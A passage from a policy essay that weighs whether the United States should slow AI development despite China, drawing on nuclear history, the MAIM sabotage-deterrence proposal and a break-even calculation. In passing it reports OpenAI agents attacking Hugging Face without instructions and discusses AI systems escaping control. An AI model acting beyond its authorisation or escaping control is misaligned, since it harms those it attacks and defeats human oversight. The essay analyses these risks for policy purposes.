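The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1945, but China now has several hundred nuclear warheads. A country with the only superintelligence would have to overcome that arsenal before it could impose its will on China. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think it might succeed, because superhuman AI scientists could quickly develop weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

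In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of five essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let a country escape nuclear retaliation. The country would need either a near-perfect defence or a surprise attack that destroyed practically all its enemy's weapons. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads and hit them at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Fearon doubts that an AI could even give the country's leaders a reliable estimate of the odds.

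The weaker country can also respond in many ways. It can build decoys, disconnect its launch systems from outside networks, or keep missile submarines in a lake where no enemy ship can follow. If missile defences became too good, it could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 2% of China's population but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. A country that grew enormously rich through AI still could not conquer it safely.

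Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control people's minds on a large scale, though he considers this fanciful. He also accepts that better AI might help a country seize less vital territory, and that its rivals might respond with a dangerous nuclear build-up. His argument is strongest for systems whose ideas people still have to turn into hardware. Nobody can say much about the limits of a true superintelligence, but Fearon argues that if it could do anything physics allows, racing to get one would make no sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with it.

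An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reaches the opposite conclusion about the race. It argues that the first mover's advantage is so large that the stalemate turns into a sprint, in which each side would launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from launching first. It concludes that ignoring the danger is rational because the danger is shared but only the winner gets the prize. This doesn't follow, since a catastrophe that kills everyone also kills the winner, and in the payoff models a high enough risk can make waiting the better choice. The sprint also depends on the prize being as large as the article assumes, which Fearon disputes. RAND, an American research organisation, suggested in July 2026 that a country that loses the sprint could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption AI causes.

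Two features of AI weaken the monopoly argument further. First, the United States controlled its nuclear monopoly, since a bomb does nothing until somebody launches it, but a country that builds superintelligence may not control it. The danger to everyone else would then come from the AI rather than from that country's power. Second, software is easy to copy. Soviet spies had the American bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium, whereas a thief who takes a model's weights has the finished product. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judge that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, so a monopoly on AI might not last long.

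Nuclear history therefore gives little support to the monopoly argument. Its supporters may still be right about superintelligence, but they would have to show that it differs from the bomb in a way that would make a short lead decisive.

Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, writes in the same collection as Fearon that what decision-makers expect from AI affects peace more than what it can do. Japan's leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 because they were desperate to avoid the alternative, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they expected to lose the AI race for good. He advises Americans not to oversell AI's military potential while they are ahead. Politicians who say that whoever wins AI wins everything are overselling it.

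### What deterrence requires

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by convincing them that they would lose more than they gained by acting. Between nuclear powers, it has four main requirements. A country must be able to retaliate after the worst attack its enemy can make, which is why the superpowers put missiles on submarines. It must know who attacked. Each side must be able to see roughly what weapons the other has. And the threat to retaliate must be believable. The destructiveness of nuclear weapons helps here, because even a small chance of losing several cities is enough to stop most leaders.

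Two countries that could threaten each other only with powerful AI would meet these requirements poorly. Nobody knows whether the victim of an AI-run attack could strike back, or whether its own systems would still work. The attacker would also be harder to identify. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an AI could imitate another country's methods, and ask whom to punish for an attack by a swarm with no clear operator. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without instructions. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe they had acted without instructions.

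Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its chips are doing. On the credibility of threats, Mueller is certain that some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, though neither side could know the exact threshold in advance. If the United States and China refrain from large attacks on each other in an age of powerful AI, it will probably be because they still have nuclear weapons.

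A more serious problem with the deterrence argument is that nuclear deterrence discouraged the superpowers from using their weapons but not from building them. By the mid-1980s they had more than 60,000 between them. A stockpile that nobody uses is expensive but mostly harmless. With AI, much of the danger comes from building the systems, which might escape control before any government decided to use them. Even if two countries completely deterred each other from attacking, they could still race to build such systems.

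### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterring countries from building superintelligence is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting that rival gain sole control of superintelligence, and that if every government knew this, none would try. It called this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War.

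In their scheme, each country watches the other's AI projects, mainly through spies. The main warning sign is full recursive self-improvement, in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research without people. If one country sees the other starting this, it can begin with covert measures, such as spoiling a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Countries would tell each other about these steps in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. They would also give each other some insight into what their data centres are doing.

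This kind of deterrence would be very useful to a country that wants to slow down. If it worked, the rival could not simply go on, so premise 2 would be false. It could also support an agreed pause, because a country that caught its rival cheating could disable the secret project instead of having to threaten to restart the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a race makes both sides hurry, whereas this deterrence would slow both down.

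Governments have sabotaged dangerous programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Germany's in the Second World War, and American hacking of North Korea's. But Iran and Germany had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea was far weaker than the United States, so none of these cases is much like attacking China or the United States at home.

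### When to attack

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and even the arrival of a new nuclear power is hard to miss. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within a week. AI has no equivalent of a nuclear test. It improves in many small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which one China is supposed to object to. A country could advance so gradually that no single step justified an attack.

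The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies this to the authors' own trigger. Companies use AI for a little more of their research with each new model, and the speed-up grows smoothly. By the time AIs do all of it, there may be almost no time left to respond. An earlier trigger would leave more time, but ordinary progress would also set it off, because a model that gets better at programming in general gets better at AI research too. Amodei said in September 2026 that the loop had begun, and Beijing responded with a statement from its commerce ministry.

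Hendrycks and Khoja, who wrote a year before Amodei's statement, distinguish research in which AI only assists people from fully automated research, and set their trigger at full automation. They say most projections have fully automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. If it proved too fast, inspections could help countries commit themselves to earlier triggers. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. This example is only partly convincing, because everybody notices when a power grid fails, but a lab could hand its last research tasks to AI without outsiders noticing.

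Opinions differ about whether gradual progress makes attacks more likely. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects gradual progress to calm both sides, since superintelligence would arrive unevenly and no single moment would give either side total dominance. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, fears a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer.

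If Kreps is right, slowing down would lengthen the period of uncertainty, a drawback that supporters of a slowdown rarely mention. But her argument depends at least as much on openness as on speed, and a slow race with inspectors would leave less uncertainty than a fast, secret one. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, since companies in a hurry neglect safety.

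### Seeing what the rival is doing

Whatever trigger governments choose, they have to notice when a rival reaches it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways to get this wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough that came from a better algorithm, which satellites cannot photograph. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

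A spy close enough to judge a rival's progress is also close enough to steal the work, and the rival can't tell which the spy intends to do. Each side would have good reason to hide its progress or feed the other false information.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous and that their plan does not add to the danger. They argue that governments already spy on each other's AI projects and would attack out of fear even without the plan, so it is better to agree on inspections. MIRI points out that the plan is circular, because it uses the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, while a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. As with the hardwired pause, watching a rival would also get harder as training needed fewer chips.

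### What sabotage could achieve

MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. It cites an estimate that the Stuxnet worm affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can go back to the last good one. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other, and both projects slowed but continued.

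The square-root rule from Gan's model suggests that destroying chips is an inefficient way to slow research. If an attack destroyed 11% of a country's chips, its research would slow by only about 6%. To halve the speed, the attacker would have to destroy three quarters of them. If American labs have 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, China would have to destroy about 94% of their chips to bring them down to its own level. A well-timed attack on one crucial training run could slow research more than these averages imply, though probably not for long.

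Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and a third RAND researcher raised an objection that applies even if sabotage works perfectly. A country loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or is attacked. Since it ends up about equally badly off either way, a determined government might as well continue the project and hope to get away with it. To deter such a government, the attacker would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. That would replace deterrence by denial, the strategists' term for a plan to make the project fail, with a plan to punish the country, which is more likely to lead to war.

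Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a government that can't be deterred. Such a government would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research, and it would have a reason to choose less alarming methods. Resisting every warning would also reveal its intentions. This is plausible, but delaying a project is a weaker result than the assured malfunction in the plan's name.

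### How far an attack might escalate

An attack on American data centres would be an attack on the United States. Wildeford and Delaney recall that the first Trump administration's nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war, in which case the United States would have deterred the sabotage and China's threat would fail. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

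Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace held because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, striking first is the normal way to keep order, and each country would constantly watch the other for a reason to strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the danger would grow as companies got better at resisting hackers, because missiles might eventually be the only threat left.

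Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics take the comparison with MAD too literally. Their plan relies on stopping a project before it is finished, so it doesn't require a surviving force to retaliate with or proof of who carried out an attack. They see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They have a point about retaliation, but I think they are inconsistent about attribution, because they also want early, limited attacks to serve as warnings. A government can hardly heed a warning if it doesn't know who sent it or mistakes it for a technical fault.

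The plan also conflicts with the security that pacing needs. Hendrycks and Khoja advise countries not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. Supporters of pacing want American labs to use the extra time to protect their models from theft, and many of the same defences would keep out saboteurs. Mueller points out more generally that a country can't both protect everything to discourage attack and stay vulnerable to reassure its rival.

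He also doubts that China wants to attack. China is behind and learns from American models, so it may prefer to let the United States do the expensive work and then copy the results. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, suggested that stealing a model could count as a maiming attack because it removes the leader's advantage. But theft would leave two countries with the dangerous system instead of one.

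The deterrence argument applies rather poorly to AI. AI gives two rivals no dependable way to punish each other, and sabotage could delay a rival's project only at a high risk of war. Some of MAIM's critics would rather make each country harder to hurt. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each protects its own and prepares its society for accidents and misuse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience before winning the race, and want the United States to prepare defences against whatever military uses of AI its rivals develop. Neither plan is meant to slow AI research, but a country that could safely spend a year in second place would lose less by being overtaken. That would weaken premise 4 and make a slowdown less risky.

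### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The United States tried to put nuclear weapons under international control while it was still the only country that had them. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

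The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Five days later its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and discuss inspection afterwards. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

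Each side asked the other to take the risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, only the Americans would have known how to build a bomb. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs with no way to check what Soviet scientists were doing.

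A better sequence might not have been enough. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build the bomb in August 1945, his spies were supplying American designs, and he was reluctant to let foreigners inspect his country. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks.

An American offer to freeze AI development today would have the same weakness as Baruch's plan, because it would ask China to stop while behind. To make the offer more acceptable, the United States could give something up early, or the agreement could let China partly catch up in capabilities that both sides consider safe.

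### What nuclear arms control offers AI

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons after both had so many that neither expected to win by building more, and once they could count each other's missiles by satellite. Their 1972 agreement capped missile launchers but not warheads, so each side put more warheads on its missiles. That was tolerable for weapons meant to stay unused, but a limit on AI that left both countries free to build systems they couldn't control would do little good.

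AI is also much more useful in peacetime. In 1946 nobody depended on atomic energy, so an international authority could have taken it over without closing any businesses. Companies, hospitals and armies already use AI, which is why Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, have little hope for conventional arms control. They propose a cartel of leading countries and companies that would give military AI recognisable features, such as distinct hardware, and might shut out firms that refused. This could make weapons easier to monitor, but it would not slow research.

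Chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. MIRI would trigger a response earlier, when a country makes advanced chips or concentrates them in data centres, because outsiders can see this happening. Brundage suggests that countries could account for how their chips have been used and keep any unexplained use too small to matter. He also separates two kinds of threat that MAIM tends to blur. One is to attack a project that looks alarming, which requires guessing a rival's intentions. The other is to enforce an agreed rule by penalising a country that breaks it.

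The threat to disable a project looks more reasonable when used in that second way, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope their plan would grow into such a system. The arms control argument therefore partly holds. Nuclear history is good evidence that bitter enemies can make agreements and keep them for years, but its treaties can't simply be copied for AI, and the agreements that worked came only after both sides had stopped expecting to win.

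In one respect, governments have a better reason for restraint with AI than they had with nuclear weapons. A country that holds back from building an AI it can't control removes one danger to itself, even if its rival does nothing in return. Giving up nuclear weapons, by contrast, made a country's enemies safer and left it hoping they would do the same.

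## Why judgements about rivals stay uncertain, and how to decide with them

"China would build it anyway" is a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if someone chose differently. Nobody can check it while the decision is still open, but historians have checked some older judgements about rivals because archives opened and people eventually talked. In the 1940s and 1950s, Americans believed that Germany was close to an atomic bomb, that the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb whatever the United States did, and that the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles.

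### The German bomb

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be "dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German scientists were as good as his own and would reach the same conclusions. His warning also helped his case for speeding up the American project.

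The Germans knew much the same physics but reached a different conclusion. They thought a bomb would take an immense effort that Germany could not manage during the war, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* puts their decision no later than the end of 1942. They continued research on a small scale, mostly on reactors. Each side judged the other by its own plans and prospects, so the Americans expected the Germans to try to build a bomb, and the Germans expected the Americans to fail.

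British scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that there would be no German bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994). British intelligence had a spy in German scientific publishing and found it suspiciously easy to keep track of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, who did not seem to be running a large project. General Leslie Groves, head of the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but he would not treat this as final until someone had explained away every contrary report.

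In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an American team that followed the Allied armies to look for German atomic research, captured papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Groves seems to have remained unsure until the following spring, when the Allies held the German laboratories and scientists.

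Groves had reason to be careful, because his agents could have missed a well-hidden project and a German bomb would have been a disaster. But outsiders cannot resolve every doubt about a secret programme, so his standard could justify continuing for as long as the war lasted. By then, he also wanted the bomb for other reasons. The Americans went on to use it against Japan, which had no bomb of its own.

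Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, took the same doubt seriously but was willing to let evidence settle it. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes his original reasoning that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. He told Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, that he stayed for a while because the Germans might find a shortcut. But the Americans were taking so long, even with all their resources, that he came to think, without needing spies, that the Germans could not build one first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

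### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present said no. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave such an effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six members, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to invite all countries to pledge not to build it.

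The six doubted that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within ten years, but argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter it from trying. If the Soviet Union attacked with one, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return, so the six were not relying on Soviet goodwill. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb replied that the Soviet Union was bound to succeed in time, so holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best. President Truman agreed with the supporters in January 1950.

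They were right that the Soviet Union was going to try. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, a group that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov had begun to study the weapon in June 1948, a year and a half before Truman's decision. The Soviet Union tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, well within the ten years. In his memoirs, published in 1990, Sakharov wrote that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his police chief, Beria, from building it, and that they would have taken American restraint for a trick or a weakness and exploited it as soon as they could. Physics Today's *Sakharov Gorbachev and nuclear reductions* mentions that Sakharov, like his American counterparts, justified his work by the danger of letting the other side have a monopoly.

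Sakharov knew the Soviet project from the inside, but he did not witness Stalin's deliberations. Stalin died in March 1953, more than two years before the decisive test. Even if Sakharov was right about Stalin, we can't infer from his view how Stalin's successors would have treated an America that had still not built the weapon.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. York had been the first director of Livermore, a laboratory that designed hydrogen bombs, but by 1975 he supported arms control. He made the most pessimistic assumption, that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. He also assumed that the United States would have kept improving its ordinary atomic bombs, as the committee wanted.

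In York's worst plausible history, the Soviet Union still tests its hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The Americans would have had a warning in August 1953, when the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. York thinks they would have responded with a crash programme, using better computers than they had in 1950, and tested their own hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. A few months' difference would hardly have mattered, because it takes years to go from a first test to a large arsenal. In the meantime, the United States could also have relied on a 500-kiloton atomic bomb, about as powerful as the Soviet bomb of 1953.

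York thought it more likely that the Soviet test would have slipped to 1957 or 1958, after the American one. In reality, the Americans exploded their first hydrogen bomb, Mike, in November 1952. Soviet scientists learned from the test that a much better design than theirs existed, and York suspected that they got clues from the fallout. Soviet weapon designers later said they had learned little from the fallout, but they still knew that somebody had succeeded.

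The same thing happens in AI. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before it answered, and kept its methods secret. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the main question was whether the approach worked at all, and that the release itself showed that it did. DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. When a rival builds something soon after we do, part of the reason may be that we went first, so the timing doesn't show that it would have built it anyway.

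York's comparison is the best reason to keep premises 2 and 4 separate. Even if Sakharov was entirely right that the Soviet Union would have gone on, the United States could still have held back without much danger, because it had a large stock of other weapons and early enough warning.

But York's alternatives can't be tested, so they remain guesses, however careful. For example, he guessed that Congress would have paid for a crash programme in 1953. People still disagree even about how close the actual race was. *Physics Today* calls it a rough tie, apparently counting the Soviet test of August 1953. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) counts only a bomb of corresponding design, which puts the Soviet Union three years behind.

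The chance of an agreement is even harder to estimate. York thought there was a much less than even chance that a delay would have let Eisenhower and Khrushchev deal with the hydrogen bomb before either country had it, but he considered the possible benefit worth some risk. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that the two governments may have missed a great opportunity for arms control, since neither asked the other whether there was an alternative. If they had asked, we would at least know whether Stalin would have refused.

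### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and two months later it put the first satellite into orbit. American intelligence estimated in 1958 that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s, far more than the United States planned. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief and boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

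The missile gap was actually in America's favour. Once American satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union, intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers in September 1961 to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably lower. Khrushchev had used secrecy to hide how few missiles he had, but the Soviet Union also used it to hide how large its germ weapons programme was. Outsiders often can't tell whether a secretive rival is hiding weakness or strength.

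President Eisenhower had doubted the missile gap all along, partly because spy planes had found so few signs of it, but he did not want to reveal what the planes could detect. The US Air Force had a reason to believe in the gap, since it would operate most of the new American missiles, and it made the highest estimates of Soviet numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, made lower ones. Kennedy's defence secretary told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap, yet the administration still expanded the missile force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the Soviet Union's real inferiority.

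AI executives with something to sell have given similar warnings. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that it was only a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in the same period. People who want a slowdown are tempted instead to believe whichever estimate makes the American lead look safest.

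### Six perceptions of Chinese progress

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, has tried to explain why Americans keep thinking that China is catching up in AI while tests of AI models keep showing it behind. Qian describes six perceptions that people bundle together. Three concern China's supposed advantages in the inputs to AI, which are talent, electricity and data. The other three concern outputs, namely selling AI products, getting people to use freely downloadable models, and spreading AI through the economy. The worry about outputs is that China is already good at everything except the frontier, so the United States would lose its one remaining advantage if it slowed down.

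She finds the same mistakes behind many of these perceptions. People treat an ambition as an achievement, a resource as a usable capability, or a few examples as typical. On talent, they point to famous researchers who returned to China, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, now chief AI scientist at Tencent. Yet most of their colleagues stayed in the United States, where people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in 2025.

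Surveillance probably gives Chinese AI labs less of a data advantage than people imagine. Only about 1.1% of the text on the web is in Chinese, the big Chinese platforms keep outsiders from collecting their data, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. Raw data also can't simply replace the specialised material that labs now need for post-training, much of which Chinese labs still buy.

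Her treatment of electricity is less balanced. She points out that China generates less electricity per person than the United States and that industry uses almost two thirds of China's supply. But data centres need spare power in particular places, not a high national average per person, and China has been adding capacity quickly. Her point about China's chip shortage is stronger, because a slowdown of a year or so would not end the shortage.

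Qian concludes that the problem is more psychological than technical. Many Americans still remember the shock of DeepSeek's success and suspect that China has some advantage the tests don't measure. If Qian is right, better tests will not reassure them, and "get ahead first" can serve as a reason never to slow down.

*Transformer* adds that Americans tend to project their own aims onto China. People in Washington and Silicon Valley usually picture one lab reaching AGI by training ever larger models, but several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. Even the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a useful tool than a finish line. Compton made a similar mistake about the Germans when he assumed they would want what he wanted.

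### When the rival does better than expected

The Soviet atomic bomb shows that rivals can also be stronger than they look. York recalls that at the end of the war, most American atomic scientists expected the Soviet Union to need four or five years to build one. It took four years and six weeks from the first American test. But most officials and members of Congress were astonished in 1949. They had forgotten the scientists' estimate or never heard it, and a Soviet bomb didn't fit their idea of the Soviet Union as a backward country.

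Many people then blamed spies for the Soviet Union's speed, as many now blame distillation for that of rivals in AI. The spies did help, but the Soviets' own work accounted for the rest. The historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved them only one or two years, according to The Irish Times (2026).

Americans had a smaller surprise in July 2026. Aqib Zakaria says in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that they had come to believe they were pulling further ahead of China, until Moonshot's Kimi K3 shattered "that illusion". Qian's critics can fairly say that the suspicion she describes is sometimes justified. A government that planned a slowdown around one reassuring number, such as the current gap in months, would have been proved wrong in 1949 and perhaps again in July 2026.

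### Testing "China would build it anyway"

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six tests of whether a counterfactual is sound. It should be clear, logically consistent, and consistent with known history, established theory and statistics. Its reasoning should also be projectable, meaning that it predicts other things people can check.

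The claim "China would build it anyway" is unclear because it doesn't specify what "it" is, how much the United States slows down, or when China would finish. A clear version might be that if American labs halved the computing power they use for research throughout 2027, a Chinese lab would have a model that can do most AI research by itself before the end of 2028. This version may be false, but people who disagreed about it would be disagreeing about the same claim.

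The reasons for the claim must be logically consistent with each other and with the imagined change, a requirement Tetlock and Belkin call cotenability. For example, some people believe both that China keeps up mainly by copying American models and that it would go just as fast if American labs had less to copy, but they can't consistently hold both beliefs in full.

To stay consistent with history, a scenario in which America slows down should change as few known facts as possible. This is surprisingly hard, because the present American government does not want to slow down and something would have to change its mind. The most likely cause is an accident much worse than the attack on Hugging Face. Beijing would hear about such an accident too, so it would be odd to assume that China stayed exactly as it is today. Kendra Schaefer, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in Trivium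 China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that only a major security incident could change Beijing's policy on releasing open models. But judging by its conduct over COVID-19, she expects Beijing to shut others out and not share what happened, so an accident could make China more careful without making it more cooperative.

Theory supports the claim over several decades, because Dafoe's mechanism puts growing pressure on any country that goes without a useful technology, but it is less helpful over a year or two. Under the security dilemma, China's effort would depend partly on how threatening the American effort looks, which is a reason to doubt the word "anyway". Past cases don't yield a useful percentage either, because one power has held back first only a handful of times, governments chose carefully when to do so, and their rivals' responses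 varied.

Projectability is the most informative test, because if China would never slow down, its current behaviour should show signs of that. In 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules and worked through the first approvals, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*. The regulators were mainly worried about political content, and a delayed release need not slow research, but they did put control ahead of speed. This is some evidence against the assumption that "China will never slow down their AI development", which The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* says is often the starting point for discussions of AI policy, even with technical staff at the leading labs. A government determined to reach AGI first would probably also gather the country's scarce chips into one project, and *Transformer*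 found no concerted move to do so.

After these tests, it is still very probable that Chinese labs would keep working on better models during an American slowdown, but nobody knows how fast, or whether their government would respond by pushing them harder. A government considering a slowdown has to decide without knowing either.

### Deciding without knowing

Fermi and Rabi suggested in 1949 how a country could decide without predicting what its rival would do. They wanted something like a ban on testing hydrogen bombs, and would have built the weapon only if that effort failed. The New York Review of Books calls their proposal the "neglected alternative" because both opponents and supporters of the hydrogen bomb disregarded it. No country could be confident that such a bomb would work without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi thought other countries would very probably detect a test. If the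 Soviet Union cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs to fall back on.

Officials could begin by replacing "China will catch up" with forecasts that name a capability and a date. According to *ChinaTalk*, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington, a co-founder of the Chinese company Zhipu predicted that China would match the model before the end of 2026, while the American think tank IAPS expected this in February 2027. If officials collected such forecasts for a few years, they would learn whose judgement to trust. They would also need forecasts for the case in which America slows down, but nobody could score those unless it did.

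They should then compare the harm from being wrong in each direction. If the United States slows down and China turns out to be faster than expected, China may overtake it. If the United States races and China turns out to be slower than expected, America will have taken the risks of moving fast for nothing, just as the Air Force's supporters spent money on missiles to close a gap that did not exist.

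Suppose that slowing down cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and that being overtaken is a fifth as bad as a catastrophe. Slowing down is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of being overtaken by less than 25 percentage points, because a 25-point rise in that chance would add as much expected harm as the 5-point cut in catastrophe risk removes.

The table shows the largest increase in the chance of being overtaken at which slowing down still breaks even. In general, this equals the reduction in catastrophe risk divided by how bad being overtaken is relative to a catastrophe.

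| Cut in the risk of catastrophe | Overtaken is a tenth as bad | A fifth as bad | Half as bad | Equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 points | 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 5 points | 50 points | 25 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 10 points | 100 points | 50 points | 20 points | 10 points |

These numbers are invented, but the calculation helps people find out what they disagree about. Two officials could agree that a slowdown adds 15 percentage points to the chance of being overtaken. But if one thinks being overtaken is a fifth as bad as catastrophe and the other thinks it is half as bad, they could still disagree about slowing down, and more intelligence about China would not settle their argument.

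The example also leaves out the cures and growth lost in a year without better AI. If that loss is 1 unit, the limit falls from 25 points to 20. And the 5 points have to be the cut in total risk, including any risk that a less careful rival adds. If slowing down reduced the risk from American projects by 8 points but raised the risk from Chinese ones by 3, the benefit would be 5 points, and if it raised the risk from Chinese ones by 8, there would be no benefit.

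A policy is worth more if it can be reversed. Suppose officials think slowing down is equally likely to raise the chance of being overtaken by 10 or 40 percentage points. Slowing down gains 3 units in the first case and loses 3 in the second, so the average gain is zero. Now suppose that halfway through, when half of the benefit and half of the added danger have arrived, officials can see which case they are in and can stop. If they stop in the bad case, they lose 1.5 units instead of 3, which raises the policy's average gain from zero to 0.75.

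This works only if they can still avert the second half of the danger. A lab that has lost its researchers or rented out its chips may take so long to restart that ending the slowdown achieves nothing, which is close to what happened to American test readiness before 1961. A sensible slowdown would therefore restrict how labs use their researchers and chips but keep both in place. Racing can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall a dangerous model after a thief has copied it or it has escaped control. That is a reason to slow down when the two options otherwise look about equal.

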